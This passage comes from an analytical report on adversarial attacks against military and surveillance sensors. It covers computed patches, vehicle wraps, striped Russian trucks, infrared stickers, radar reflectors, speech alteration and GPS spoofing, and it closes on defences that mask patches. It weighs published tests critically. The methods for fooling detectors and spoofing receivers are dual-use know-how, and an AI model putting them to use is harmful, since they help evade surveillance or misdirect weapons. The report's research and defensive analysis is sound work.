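where W is the object's real width, d its distance and f the focal length of the lens expressed in pixels. For an invented camera 1,920 pixels wide with a 90-degree field of view, f is 960. The Jeep's patch would then be about 38 pixels wide from 100 feet and fewer than 10 from 400 feet. An attack drone that dives on a truck passes through the range at which its camera can resolve the pattern.

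The same formula also weakens the argument about distant cameras. A camera that can recognise a truck from 250 kilometres must have a very long lens, and the longer focal length enlarges the paint as much as the truck. The pattern's visibility therefore depends on how many pixels the vehicle fills. When the truck is only just recognisable, a small patch may cover too few pixels to work, but a pattern of broad shapes over the whole body would lose less detail.

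Outdoor measurements also give direct evidence that 100 feet is not a general limit. Woo and Lee (2026) include them in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* and credit them to a 2022 paper by Du, Chen and colleagues. Printed patches of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres, no larger than the one on the Jeep, were placed on the roofs of real cars. From a height of about 40 metres (130 feet), the detector's confidence for a car with a roof patch averaged between 20% and 34% of its confidence for the same car without one. From a drone at 60 metres (about 200 feet), the figure ranged from 21% to 75%, depending on the car and the light.

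If a plain car scores 0.9, the same car with a patch would score between about 0.2 and 0.7 from 60 metres, so a detector with a threshold of 0.5 would miss it only in some conditions. The attackers also had full access to the detector, an older YOLOv3. Still, these patches worked at heights where the RAND patches had no effect, probably because their makers had computed them against aerial images at a more suitable scale.

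The same paper shows that a ranking of designs in simulation may not hold outdoors. In simulation, strips laid on the ground around a car lowered the detector's confidence by 86%, compared with 73% for the roof patch. Outdoors, the roof patch worked better, and the detector kept 43% and 75% of its confidence in the two cases measured with strips. Woo and Lee think the strips' effect depends on the surroundings, so small placement errors and changes in viewing angle spoil it, while a roof patch moves with the car.

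As a drone approaches a painted truck, its camera captures the pattern more clearly, which helps the pattern fool the detector. But the camera also captures the truck at every size from a few pixels to the whole frame, and one confident detection along the way may be enough to give the truck away. Many drones will also have locked onto a target well before the last hundred feet. The pattern therefore has to work during the search, when the truck is still small in the image.

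### What the TNO range test measured

A result from the Dutch research organisation TNO seems to show an attack working at several kilometres. Van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf (2024), in *Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type*, used recordings of nine vehicles, including a T-72 tank and a pickup truck, driving in circles at set distances from the cameras. They computed one attack from infrared footage at 1,500 metres and tried it at the other distances. The figures are mAP on a scale from 0 to 100.

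| Distance | Without attack | With attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 m | 86 | 9 |
| 2,000 m | 81 | 5 |
| 2,500 m | 69 | 15 |
| 3,000 m | 48 | 8 |
| 3,500 m | 50 | 8 |
| 4,000 m | 40 | 1 |
| 4,500 m | 10 | 0 |

The attack added faint, nearly invisible noise to the whole camera image rather than a pattern to the vehicles. An opponent would therefore have to break into the camera or its data link, and would need the model's parameters to compute the noise. The noise stays the same size in pixels whether the tank is one kilometre away or four, whereas a painted pattern shrinks with the tank, so the table doesn't show at what distance paint would work. It does rule out the explanation that patterns failed outdoors because small or distant vehicles are harder to hide, since they are evidently no harder once the attacker controls every pixel. Paint is limited by how much of the pattern reaches the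 sensor intact.

Random noise of the same strength left the average score unchanged at 55, so the effect came from how the noise was computed. The effect did not carry over well to another camera. When van Lier and colleagues applied noise computed for daytime infrared images to visible-light images, which had a separate detector, it lowered mAP by only 29% on average.

The column without any attack shows that the detector rarely found even plain vehicles at 4,500 metres, so a pattern could hardly have reduced detection further.

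### A whole car wrapped in a computed pattern

Di, Cai and colleagues (2026), of the Xi'an Research Institute of High Technology, covered nearly all the bodywork of a Peugeot 307 in film printed with an adversarial pattern. They believe their study, *Does Adversarial Camouflage Really Work on Real Objects?*, is the first measured test of a full-body adversarial pattern on a real vehicle. They took 394 daytime photographs of the car outdoors, with and without the film. They turned the car to face north, south, east and west, and photographed it from all around at two distances and from a roof about two storeys up. The photographs were all taken at fairly close range.

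The detectors were public models trained on COCO, a dataset of everyday photographs, and used a confidence threshold of 0.25. The table gives their miss rates in percent, first for the plain vehicle and then for the patterned one. The team reports results from simulations and scale models for only three of the detectors.

| Detector | Simulation | Scale model | Real car |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 28.78 to 59.50 | 31.56 to 19.84 | 3.87 to 17.00 |
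| YOLOv8 | 29.20 to 63.20 | 39.66 to 47.29 | 4.66 to 10.50 |
| YOLO11 | | | 4.39 to 7.35 |
| RT-DETR | 13.09 to 63.27 | 32.78 to 62.78 | 0.00 to 2.50 |
| Faster R-CNN | | | 13.60 to 10.40 |
| SSD | | | 14.10 to 12.70 |

In simulation, the pattern raised the detectors' miss rates by 30 to 50 percentage points. On the real car, the increase was a little over 40% as large for YOLOv5, 17% as large for YOLOv8 and 5% as large for RT-DETR. Even in the worst case, YOLOv5 detected the wrapped car in 83% of the pictures.

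Di and colleagues offer several reasons for the loss. They had computed the pattern for a different car, so they had to stretch and crop it to fit the Peugeot panel by panel, then blend the seams. The pattern also existed only at the size for 1:24 scale models. A neural network enlarged it and filled in fine detail, but that detail was a guess at how a sharper image would look and wasn't optimised to lower a detector's score. Sunlight, reflections from the film and the printer's colours changed the pattern further, although the team had chosen matte film to reduce glare. The windows, wheels and headlights, which help a detector recognise a car, stayed bare. The experiment doesn't separate these causes, so it doesn't show which one to fix first.

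Detection of plain cars also differed between simulation and reality, which may matter as much as anything on the team's list. YOLOv5 missed 29% of the plain cars in simulation but missed the real plain car only 4% of the time. Many of the simulated cars were evidently hard to detect already, and a small drop in confidence is enough to lose a detection that barely clears the threshold. In one outdoor picture, the pattern lowered a detector's confidence from 0.90 to 0.74. The car would still be detected at a threshold of 0.25, but a drone set to ignore anything below 0.8 would have missed it.

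Some of the smaller changes are probably noise. The team needed about a week to make and fit the film, so the two sets of pictures differ in light and camera position as well as in the pattern. Faster R-CNN's miss rate was 3.2 points lower for the wrapped car than for the plain one. The film is unlikely to have helped the detector, so the conditions alone can evidently change the rate by about three points. The rises for YOLO11 and RT-DETR are no larger. If about half of the pictures show each version of the car, each of these rises amounts to five or six pictures, while the YOLOv5 result amounts to about 26 and is much harder to attribute to chance.

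YOLOv5 is also closely related to YOLOv3, the model the team had computed the pattern against. Across the three YOLO versions, the pattern had less effect on newer models. This is consistent with the simulations, in which a pattern computed against one detector had less effect on detectors that were not closely related to it, but three models are too few to establish a trend.

The test didn't include a control car wrapped in a pattern that hadn't been optimised, so it's impossible to say how much of YOLOv5's 13-point difference came from the optimisation and how much came from simply covering the Peugeot in blotchy film.

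A smaller evening test in the paper is harder to interpret. In 200 pictures taken from late afternoon to dusk, YOLOv5 missed the wrapped car only 7.6% of the time, and SSD never missed it. Di and colleagues suggest that dim light hides the texture and leaves the outline visible, but they took no pictures of the plain car at dusk for comparison. SSD had missed even the plain car 14% of the time by day, so other things probably also made the car easier to detect in the evening pictures.

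The other test used a small drone, which took 26 pictures from overhead. Detectors labelled the wrapped car a snowboard, a mobile phone and a bottle. The team infers that patterns work especially well from above, where the camera sees mostly the roof and few wheels or grilles. This would matter a great deal for drones, but the paper gives no miss rate and no comparison with the plain car. Models trained on everyday photographs are often poor at overhead views. When Hartnett and colleagues tested such a model on clean aerial photographs of cars without further training, its mAP was zero. Those cars were much smaller in the image than the Peugeot, so the comparison is rough, but the plain car might have received some of the same odd labels.

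Jalopnik's *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms* (2026) reports that Bill Swearingen, a security specialist, showed another wrapped car, a Toyota Yaris in a computer-generated pattern, at the Def Con security conference in Las Vegas in August 2026. Swearingen says such patterns have defeated 11 open-source surveillance algorithms. The article gives no detection rates, so the Peugeot remains the better guide to how well a wrap works.

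### Striped trucks in Ukraine

In late May 2026, pro-Russian bloggers began posting photographs of army trucks painted in black-and-white stripes. One blogger said the stripes on a Kamaz truck were an attempt to confuse enemy drones' guidance systems, according to Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in 'zebra' camouflage* (2026), reprinted from France 24. By 1 June, Newdick had identified two designs in *Russian Trucks Get 'Dazzle' Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (2026), one with roughly straight zebra stripes and one with swirling, leaf-like shapes. Both designs extended over the wheels and tyres, which were among the parts left bare on the Peugeot.

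The US-funded broadcaster RFE/RL suggested in early June that the swirls might mean the patterns were already evolving. But Newdick's photographs from the first days include both designs, so crews may instead have been trying both at the same time.

The paint appeared as Ukraine stepped up drone attacks on trucks up to 200 kilometres behind the front. Many of these attacks used the Hornet, a drone whose degree of autonomy differs between accounts. Vesti.bg's *Тактика от 100 години*, which relays a report in The Telegraph, says that such strikes increased fourfold between February and May and that the Hornet's software was trained on thousands of hours of footage of Russian equipment.

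Geert De Cubber, who works on autonomous systems at Belgium's military academy, told RFE/RL that stripes might work on a model trained in this way. Dark green paint and the painted letter Z are obvious cues for recognizing Russian trucks, and he expects a detector trained without striped trucks to be worse at recognizing them. He also said that weapons developers want narrow models, so that a detector trained on military buses doesn't label school buses as military. This narrowness also makes it easier to disguise a military bus.

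Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, told RFE/RL that the paint pushes trucks "out of distribution". He expects any one design to work only briefly, because Ukraine can retrain its models on thousands of pictures of striped vehicles. Russia can then change the design.

The published tests make this explanation plausible but don't quantify it. In the RAND team's digital trials, a large random patch cut one detector's mAP from 45 to 27 but had no effect on the Humvee detector. In Woo and Lee's digital test, a random patch on the roof lowered mAP from 56 to 20. An uncomputed pattern can thus account for anywhere from none to most of the loss in detection accuracy, depending on the detector.

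The Peugeot test may understate the effect of stripes on a military drone. Its detectors were trained on a huge variety of photographs, which Di and colleagues suspect made them rely more on shape. A small model trained mainly on dark green trucks may rely more on colour. There is no public information on what the Hornet's model was trained on or how often its makers update it, and knowing both would mostly answer how well stripes work against it.

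### Would a person or a thermal camera see the truck anyway?

Several Ukrainian commentators doubted the paint from the start. UNIAN's *Камуфляж "под зебру" может обмануть украинские дроны* reports the view that dazzle camouflage, which navies used in the First World War, worked for large, distant ships against optical rangefinders but makes almost no sense against machine vision. The history is right, but the success or failure of naval dazzle has no bearing on the trucks' stripes, because the two rely on different mechanisms. Naval dazzle made it hard for a person at a periscope to judge a ship's course and speed. The trucks' stripes would need only to be a pattern the model has never seen.

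The objection about human operators is more serious. The Ukrainian outlet Defence Express, quoted by Vesti.bg, expects the stripes to have little effect once a truck is in an operator's sights. Infobae's *Cómo esconderse de los drones asesinos* (2026), a translation from The Economist, noted in July that people still flew most combat drones remotely. The stripes probably make trucks more vulnerable to those drones, since a striped truck on a country road is easier to spot than a green one.

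Whether the objection holds for AI-assisted drones depends on what the operator looks at. RFE/RL reports that a Hornet operator selects an object that the software may already have flagged, which could let one person supervise several drones. A spokesman for Brave1, the Ukrainian government's military technology initiative, told the broadcaster that a human always authorises the strike. The paint could still work under these conditions, because although an operator watching one video feed will see the striped truck, one who watches six and waits for the software to mark something may never look at the part of the image where it stands. Newdick likewise presumes that the paint is meant for the autonomous search and not for the last seconds of an attack.

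Thermal cameras record heat, so black and white paint on a truck with a hot engine may look much the same in their images. Defence Express said an operator using one might not notice the stripes. An expert quoted in RUSI's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026) said the stripes' effectiveness depends on the quality of the sensors and algorithms, how a drone combines its ordinary and thermal cameras, and whether the paint reduces the truck's heat signature. Stripes that confuse a cheap drone with one daylight camera could therefore fail against a slightly more expensive model.

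The paint could also backfire. Newdick points out that Ukraine could train drones to hunt for the stripes, because nothing else on the battlefield looks like them and any vehicle painted with them is hostile. IQT, an investment firm that serves US intelligence agencies, similarly concluded in *The Promises and Perils of Adversarial Camouflage* that computed patches may fool a vehicle detector but are themselves easy to detect. Russia could respond by varying the patterns so much that no detector could learn them all, though it's unclear how hard that variation would be for a detector to overcome.

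### Tyres, shading and painted outlines

Russia had tried to confuse image recognition well before the trucks. From about August 2023, satellite photographs showed bombers and strike aircraft with old tyres laid across their wings, among them a Tu-95 at Engels air base. The tyres break up the simple shape, smooth surfaces and clean edges that an aircraft has when seen from above. Newdick recalls that Russia also shaded ships based in Crimea in the same period to disrupt their silhouettes.

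The likely target was the seeker software in some cruise missiles, which works differently from a drone's object detector. It compares the camera's view with a stored reference image of the object to be hit, so a mismatch can defeat it even if it was not trained to recognize aircraft in general.

In September 2024, Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, called the tyres a "classic unclassified example" and said that many computer vision models have difficulty identifying a plane with tyres on its wings. Newdick's publication takes this as confirmation of its earlier guess about Russia's purpose. Moore's remark is good evidence that the trick can work on some models, but it doesn't show that any Ukrainian missile missed an aircraft because of tyres. Moore also noted that programmers might spend a great deal of time on one disguise only to face another.

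According to RFE/RL, Russia has painted the shapes of aircraft and submarines on its bases to draw missiles onto empty concrete. A painted outline costs almost nothing and may fool software that matches shapes in overhead images. But it has no height, so it casts no shadow and looks wrong from the side, and a person who compares two pictures taken at different hours could notice both. It is most likely to work against a weapon that selects its target only once, without human review.

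By July 2026, some Russian drones had dazzle paint too. Infobae presumes that the paint is meant to make them harder for Ukrainian interceptor drones to identify. It might work better on drones than on trucks, because an interceptor has little time to identify a small, fast target, but no test of this is public.

### No measured effect on losses

Neither side has published figures on whether striped trucks survive longer. The closest thing to a baseline comes from Tochnyi, an open-source monitoring group, which located 130 strikes on Russian logistics vehicles in May 2026, according to Vesti.bg. Most of them happened before the striped paint could have become common. A drop in strikes in later months would not show that the stripes worked, because the number of drones, the weather and road traffic also change.

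A useful measurement would compare striped and plain trucks on the same roads. If a tenth of all trucks had stripes but only a twentieth of the trucks hit did, that would be evidence that the paint helped, unless crews had reserved it for safer routes. Nobody outside the Russian army knows what share of its trucks have stripes. Strike videos are a poor guide to the share among trucks hit, because Ukraine chooses which videos to release. They also don't show whether software or a person found the truck.

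The remaining evidence consists of statements by interested parties. Brave1's spokesman told RFE/RL in June that Russia kept testing new camouflage and Ukraine kept adapting, but declined to discuss specifics. By July, Infobae was reporting a Brave1 spokesman's claim that Ukraine adapted faster. A Ukrainian agency would probably say this whether or not the stripes were working. Russia's continued effort suggests that some of its units think the paint is worth having, but paint is cheap enough to try even if it is unlikely to work.

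### Lawful ruses and protected status

The law of war permits nearly all of this. Article 37 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions lists camouflage and decoys among the lawful ruses of war. It forbids perfidy, which means killing, injuring or capturing opponents by leading them to believe that the law protects someone or something, with the intention of betraying that belief. Stripes that make a model mistake a truck for a snowboard aren't perfidy, because they don't feign protected status. Article 38 forbids misuse of the red cross emblem, such as painting it on an ammunition truck, even if no attack follows. The law would be less clear about a pattern that looks like ordinary camouflage to people but makes a model label the truck an ambulance. The rule on perfidy refers to the confidence of an adversary, and lawyers could dispute whether a label inside a drone counts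 as confidence. Such a pattern could also endanger real ambulances, because an army that had lost drones or targets to it might stop sparing whatever its software labels an ambulance.

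## Deceiving thermal cameras, radar and radio receivers

Ordinary paint does little against a thermal camera, a radar or a radio receiver, so an opponent has to change something other than colour. Some deceptions fool only the model, not a person examining the same image or recording, and retraining can correct the model's error. Others feed the sensor a false signal that also misleads the person, and retraining can't correct the false measurement.

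### Thermal cameras

A thermal camera measures the infrared radiation that surfaces give off because they are warm. By the Stefan–Boltzmann law, each square metre of surface radiates

j = ε · σ · T⁴

where T is the absolute temperature, σ is a physical constant, and ε is the emissivity, a number between 0 and 1 that compares the material with a perfect radiator. Visible colour does not appear in the formula. Most paints have a high emissivity whatever their colour, which is why Russia's stripes may not show up in thermal images. Sunshine can warm the dark stripes more than the white ones, but that contrast fades in shade and at night.

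An opponent could heat or cool parts of the surface instead. But heat spreads, which blurs the edges of a pattern, and the temperatures drift, as *AdvDyn* (2026) points out. Changing the emissivity avoids both problems. A surface that radiates poorly also reflects more of the radiation from its surroundings, so the camera receives

ε · σ · T⁴ + (1 − ε) · σ · T_s⁴

where T_s is the temperature of the surroundings. Suppose a car's bonnet is at 40°C and everything around it is at 20°C. With an emissivity of 0.8, typical of a car's surface, the bonnet looks to the camera as if it were at about 36°C. Aluminium film with an emissivity of 0.1, stuck to the same hot metal, looks as if it were at about 22°C.

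Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Infrared Adversarial Car Stickers*, used this effect on real cars. They took infrared photographs of a Mercedes with its engine running, fitted them onto a 3D model, and computed five stickers to lower the score from the detector Faster R-CNN. The stickers have only one tone in infrared, so the team could vary only their outlines and positions. The team then filmed two real cars in car parks and ran 3,688 images through the detector. The table gives the detector's miss rates in percent.

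| Stickers on the car | Engine running | Engine off for an hour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 1.86 |
| Random shapes | 6.21 | 5.72 |
| Computed shapes | 91.49 | 88.42 |

In daylight, no detector missed the wrapped Peugeot more than 17% of the time. The stickers probably did better because the team had computed them for the same car model and detector used in the test, and because two sharply different tones can be reproduced on a real car more faithfully than a printed pattern with fine detail. The comparison with random shapes, a control that the Peugeot test lacked, shows that nearly all of the stickers' effect came from their computed design.

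But the conditions were easy for the attacker. The camera stood on a tripod one to two metres high, and the simulations covered distances of only one to eight metres, so the experiment gives little evidence of how the stickers would work against a drone. Zhu and colleagues tried other detectors only in simulation, where six of them missed the stickered car between 73% and 96% of the time. Two of the six also missed a car with random stickers in nearly half of cases or more. A person looking at the thermal image would still see a car with dark patches on it, so the stickers exploit the model rather than the camera. Shiny film would also stand out to an ordinary camera in daylight.

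A vehicle watched by both visible-light and infrared cameras needs a pattern that works on both. *CDUPatch* (2025) describes a method that photographs printed colours to learn how each one appears in infrared, then computes a single pattern for both cameras. In *MEC-Patch*, Huang, Nie and colleagues (2026) argue that temperature-based methods depend too much on light, wind and the state of the vehicle. They instead build a patch from industrial materials with known colour and emissivity. There are no intermediate values between aluminium and ceramic, so the software cannot follow a gradient and uses an evolutionary search instead. The search keeps the best of many candidate patches, recombines them and repeats the process.

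When the patch was digitally added to real drone images, the attack succeeded against 64% to 82% of vehicles, depending on the detector. A random patch succeeded against 2% to 11%. In simulated snow, desert and night-time city scenes, the attack's average success rate was 56.5%. A patch computed to fool one detector succeeded against another 36% to 63% of the time.

Huang and colleagues made no physical test, and their infrared model leaves out reflected radiation. They argue that a change in temperature makes the whole pattern brighter or darker but preserves its relative contrast. With reflection included, the difference between two materials is

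(ε₁ − ε₂) · σ · (T⁴ − T_s⁴)

and this falls to zero when the vehicle is as warm as its surroundings. The team does assume that the vehicle is warmer, which is reasonable for a truck on the road but not for one that has stood overnight. The small loss of effect on the Mercedes after an hour with the engine off fits the formula. The loss of contrast may not matter much to the truck's crew, because a cold truck is harder to see in infrared anyway.

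*AdvDyn* describes a panel of 24 cells that change emissivity electrically without changing temperature. A crew could use it to switch patterns during a journey, faster than an opponent could retrain a detector. Unlike film, the panel needs power, and it would have to survive on a vehicle.

### Radar images

SAR builds its images from the echoes of its own pulses. An opponent can alter how strongly objects on the ground reflect these pulses, or transmit signals that the radar processes as echoes.

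The simplest device is a corner reflector, three metal plates at right angles, which sends a radar pulse back the way it came. According to Zhang and colleagues, a reflector one foot wide can have a radar cross-section of 500 square metres, which makes a bright spot large enough to obscure nearby objects.

The RAND team trained a detector to find vehicles in radar scenes and identify each as one of ten military types. The scenes consisted of real radar images of vehicles stitched onto larger backgrounds, and the team added the calculated echo of a one-foot reflector. mAP fell from 57 to 32 with a reflector at the centre of each vehicle, but stayed at 57 with the reflectors scattered at random. After the team retrained the detector on vehicles with reflectors, mAP rose to 56.

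The unchanged score with scattered reflectors also suggests that a lone reflector was a poor decoy for this model. If the detector had confidently mistaken bare reflectors for vehicles, the false alarms would have lowered its mAP. The fall to 32 is harder to interpret, because it may be partly due to vehicles that the detector found but assigned to the wrong type.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that putting reflectors on a vehicle is a poor tactic, since retraining removes the effect and the bright spots attract attention. However, they tested retraining against only one reflector size in one position. They expect that larger reflectors, or several together, could obscure the whole scene and hide the vehicle's own echo, which retraining could not fix.

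Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025) examined how much better carefully placed reflectors would do in *SAIPAS*, a study with funding from the US Air Force. Earlier work had assumed that the attacker knows the radar's direction. A reflector works only within a limited range of angles, so an attacker who doesn't know this direction has to cover all sides. The team pointed four reflectors towards four quarters of the horizon and used an evolutionary search to adjust their positions and orientations. They calculated the echoes from many directions with a physical model, then turned them into images with the same processing used for real radar echoes.

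The four reflectors made the classifier used in the search give a wrong label 69.1% of the time, compared with 7.4% for four randomly positioned reflectors with the same coverage. Eight optimised reflectors raised the rate to 82.2%, and when the attacker knew the exact viewing angle it reached 99.2%. Earlier studies had in effect reported only this last case, the most favourable to the attacker.

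Causing a radar recognition system to label a howitzer as a tank doesn't conceal the howitzer. The simulation leaves out radar shadows and echoes that bounce between the reflectors and the hull. In the field, a crew would have to mount the reflectors precisely, perhaps over a hatch or a gun sight, and readjust them if the vehicle moved relative to its background. Lemeire and colleagues state that nobody has yet physically demonstrated an adversarial attack on a radar recognition system.

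They also argue that attackers have little need for subtlety, because people find radar images hard to interpret and rely on software. The RAND team concludes the opposite, because simple image processing can find the same bright spots without AI. Much depends on location, since four strong reflections would invite a closer look in an empty field but might not beside a metal barn.

*Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection* (Zhang, Qin and Wang, 2026) proposes dimming the target instead, using a computed pattern that subtracts brightness from ships in radar images. The detector's mean average precision (mAP) fell from 97.9 to 37.2 under the looser rule for how closely a predicted box must fit the ship. The share of ships it missed rose from 4% to 41%, and false alarms rose from about one in 23 images to one per image.

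The team edited finished images and used the ships' known positions to place the pattern. It envisages a jammer that would have the same effect, but dimming an echo is much harder than adding one. The jammer's signal has to arrive as the exact opposite of the echo, so that the two cancel. If two equally strong signals are out of step by an angle φ from perfect cancellation, what remains has the strength

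2 · sin(φ/2)

compared with the echo alone. At 60 degrees this equals 1, and the cancellation achieves nothing. For a radar with a wavelength of 3 centimetres, 60 degrees corresponds to half a centimetre in the path of the signal. A jammer would need that accuracy for every reflecting part of a ship that rolls in the waves.

Adding false objects is more practical. A transmitter can record a radar's pulse and send back a copy. The radar calculates distance from the time a pulse takes to return, so a copy sent one microsecond late appears as an object 150 metres farther away. To form a sharp object in the image, the copies must change from pulse to pulse as real echoes would while the aircraft or satellite carrying the radar passes, so the deceiver has to track the radar very accurately.

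The image then shows a vehicle where there is none, and the model and the analyst both interpret it correctly. Zhang and colleagues therefore see no operational reason to use such a transmitter merely to add noise that fools AI. They did not test one, and they leave its effectiveness to specialised studies. An opponent's receivers might also detect the transmitter's signal.

### Intercepted speech

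Those trying to deceive a radio interception system can also exploit either the model or the sensor, but here they produce the signal themselves. A receiver records a conversation, and software tries to identify the speaker and transcribe the words. The speakers can alter their audio before transmission, as long as the intended listener still understands it.

Zhang and colleagues tested four alterations on a public speaker-identification model, using Mandarin recordings of 100 people.

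| Alteration | Speakers correctly identified |
|---|---|
| None | 82% |
| Quieter signal | 75% |
| Computed noise (adversarial attack) | 70% |
| Added static | 56% |
| Lower sampling rate | 32% |

The computed attack, which Carlini and Wagner published in 2018, adds noise that people can't hear and is designed to make a transcription model write a sentence of the attacker's choice. In the RAND team's demonstration, a recording of "we plan on retreating" came out as "continue forward". The attack degraded speaker identification less than ordinary static did, and much less than lowering the sampling rate, which is the number of times per second the sound is measured. Cutting that rate by only 10% degraded identification significantly, although people did not notice the difference.

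Crude methods can thus work better than computed ones, and they require no knowledge of the model. The comparison was not quite fair to the computed noise, because the team had designed it against a transcription model and then tested it on a model with a different task. The team confirmed that the attack can succeed every time against a transcription model to which the attacker has full access. Crude methods also don't always work, since random thermal stickers and randomly placed radar reflectors did almost nothing. The lower sampling rate probably worked because it made every recording unlike those the model had learned from, just as stripes may make a truck unlike the trucks in a model's training images.

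If that is the cause, the repair is simple. The RAND team suggests training on many sampling rates or converting all recordings to the lowest rate before analysis. The team also found that recordings altered by the three crude methods formed separate groups in a statistical comparison, so a defender with a large collection of normal traffic could flag them. The computed noise was much harder to distinguish.

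But the computed noise may not survive a real radio link. When the team sent original and altered clips through a small radio transmitter, both arrived with too much static for the transcription model to work. In the field, ordinary interference may prevent transcription without any attack. Later attacks are more robust. One, called FAKEBOB, needs only the model's outputs and succeeded in 70% to 100% of tests in which a loudspeaker played the sound to a microphone. Researchers usually run such tests in a quiet room, with the loudspeaker next to the microphone.

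Even the most effective method in the table left 32% of identifications correct. The software would still correctly identify an officer who transmits often about one time in three, though its results would also include wrong names. The method hinders automated searches through thousands of channels, but a human listener who knows the officer's voice would still recognise it.

### Satellite navigation

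A satellite navigation receiver measures when signals from several satellites arrive. Each signal states when and where it left its satellite, which gives one equation per satellite:

r_i = |x − s_i| + c · b

Here r_i is the speed of light c multiplied by the travel time of signal i, as measured by the receiver's clock. The satellite's position is s_i, the receiver's position is x, and b is the error of the receiver's clock. Four satellites are enough to solve for the three coordinates of x and for b. A spoofer transmits imitation signals whose timing fits a different x, so the receiver calculates a false position even though it solves the equations correctly. The error doesn't involve AI, and it deceives anyone who relies on the receiver.

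Navigation satellites orbit at about 20,000 kilometres, which makes their signals weak and easy to disturb, according to *Deep Sequence-to-Sequence Models for GNSS Spoofing Detection* (2025). Civilian GPS signals also lack authentication, so a receiver can lock on to a stronger imitation, which is called spoofing. Jamming instead drowns the signals in noise, so the receiver gives no position at all. Russian transmitters combine the two, according to the Estonian broadcaster ERR's summary of a report in *The Telegraph*. They first jam a drone's receiver, then send it a false signal while it searches for a new one.

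Suppose a drone is flying north and the false signal places it 50 kilometres east of its true position. The autopilot steers west to regain the planned route, and the drone ends up 50 kilometres too far west. According to ERR, this is why Ukrainian drones bound for targets in Russia turn towards NATO countries. A navigation expert told the newspaper that Russian signals also shift a drone's clock by years or decades, which can crash its computer.

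For intelligence, the more important effect is on the positions a drone reports for other objects. The drone's software finds a truck's coordinates by adding the truck's measured direction and distance to the drone's own position. Any error in the drone's position therefore shifts every truck it reports by the same amount. A detector may recognise a truck correctly while the map shows it a kilometre from its true position. If a radar satellite reports the same truck in its true position, fusion software may count two trucks.

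Spoofing also works on phones. *GNSS Spoofing in Mobile Devices* (2026) describes an experiment in which false signals to a phone led a driver up to a kilometre from the intended destination without the driver noticing. A photograph taken on that phone would carry the false position in its location tag. Spoofing affects every phone in range, including those of honest witnesses, so photographs that agree on a location may all have the same error.

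Large shifts in a GPS position are easier to notice than small ones. *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms* (2026) notes that most defences ignore shifts of up to 10 metres, which look like normal GPS error. Ten metres hardly matters on a map of troop positions, but it could make a small guided weapon miss.

The best-documented spoofing of 2025 and 2026 comes from Kaliningrad, the Russian territory between Lithuania and Poland. The Straits Times' *Russia can falsify GPS signals deep into Europe, Lithuania says*, a Reuters report from May 2026, cites a Lithuanian regulator who counted 36 spoofing antennas there, up from three in early 2025, and put their range at up to 450 kilometres. Russia has frequently denied accusations of interference. LB.ua's *У Литві заявили що Росія може підміняти GPS-сигнали до 450 км* (2026) adds that the range estimate is based on disruptions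 to the system aircraft use to broadcast their positions.

That origin matters, because radio signals of this kind travel roughly in straight lines and the Earth's curvature blocks them. The greatest distance in kilometres between two antennas at heights h₁ and h₂ in metres is about

4.1 · (√h₁ + √h₂)

For a transmitter 100 metres above the sea and an airliner at 10,000 metres, this gives 450 kilometres, which matches the regulator's figure. For a drone at 200 metres, it gives about 100 kilometres. Kaliningrad's transmitters could therefore mislead low-flying drones over much of Lithuania but probably not over Estonia. The expert ERR cites also saw spoofing in live data along the Estonian–Russian border, which suggests that other transmitters are operating there.

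Several drones strayed in May 2026. Defense News' *How Russia is turning Ukraine's drones against NATO* (2026) reports that one hit a Latvian oil depot on 7 May and that a Romanian F-16 shot down another, believed to be Ukrainian, over Estonia on 19 May. *Ukrainian drone strike on empty Baltic fuel depot prompts top-level resignation* (Höller, 2026) cites a Ukrainian official who blamed Russian spoofing for diverting the drones. Ukraine's foreign minister said investigations had proved the drones were deliberately diverted. Russia denied steering them.

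False signals are well documented in the region, but the cause of any one crash is uncertain. Jamming, which only blocks a drone's signal, can also make it drift across a border, and Ukraine has an interest in blaming Russia for damage to its allies. Accounts often confuse jamming with spoofing. For example, the 2025 interference with the European Commission president's aircraft often appears in lists of spoofing incidents, but according to The Straits Times it was jamming.

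A Norwegian exercise is a clearer demonstration because the organisers controlled the signals and knew the helicopter's true position. TechSpot's *Norway spent 40 minutes convincing a helicopter's GPS it was flying* (2026) reports that the organisers fed the helicopter's GPS receiver a false track out to sea for 40 minutes.

Ukraine's newer long-range drones carry antennas that filter out false signals, along with cameras and inertial sensors, which track a drone's motion without any outside signal. In *GNSS-denied geolocalization of UAVs by visual matching of onboard camera images*, Kinnari, Verdoja and Kyrki (2021) describe software that compares the view from the drone with an aerial map and keeps the positions that fit best. A radio transmitter can't falsify this match, though changes to the ground might disturb it. Over open water there is nothing to match, and the errors of inertial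 sensors grow with time, which makes navigation particularly hard for drones that follow the Baltic coast towards Russia's oil ports.

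## Defending vision systems against deceptive patterns

A camera records a patterned truck correctly, so a defender can counter the pattern in software without replacing the sensor. Software can blank out suspicious areas before the image reaches the detector, developers can train the detector on attacked images, and later processing can check its detections against earlier frames and other sensors. Most published tests of the image defences use people carrying printed patches or wearing patterned clothes, so their results are only a rough guide to how well the defences would work for trucks.

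### Finding and masking patches

An adversarial patch usually differs measurably from the rest of the image, and several defences look for that difference and suppress it. Local gradients smoothing (LGS) dampens areas where neighbouring pixels differ sharply. Jedi masks areas of high entropy, where pixel values vary with little order. Newer methods add a second model. NAPGuard is trained on examples to draw boxes around patches, while NutNet is trained to recognise clean images and masks areas that don't resemble them.

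*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compares nine defences against 13 patch attacks on 11 detectors. Without a defence, the patches cut the detectors' average precision in detecting people to a mean of 31. The weakest defence raised it to 56, and the best three (NutNet, PAD and NAPGuard) to about 76. NutNet needed less than a tenth of a second per image. PAD needed about 30 seconds, which might be acceptable for a satellite picture but not for drone video.

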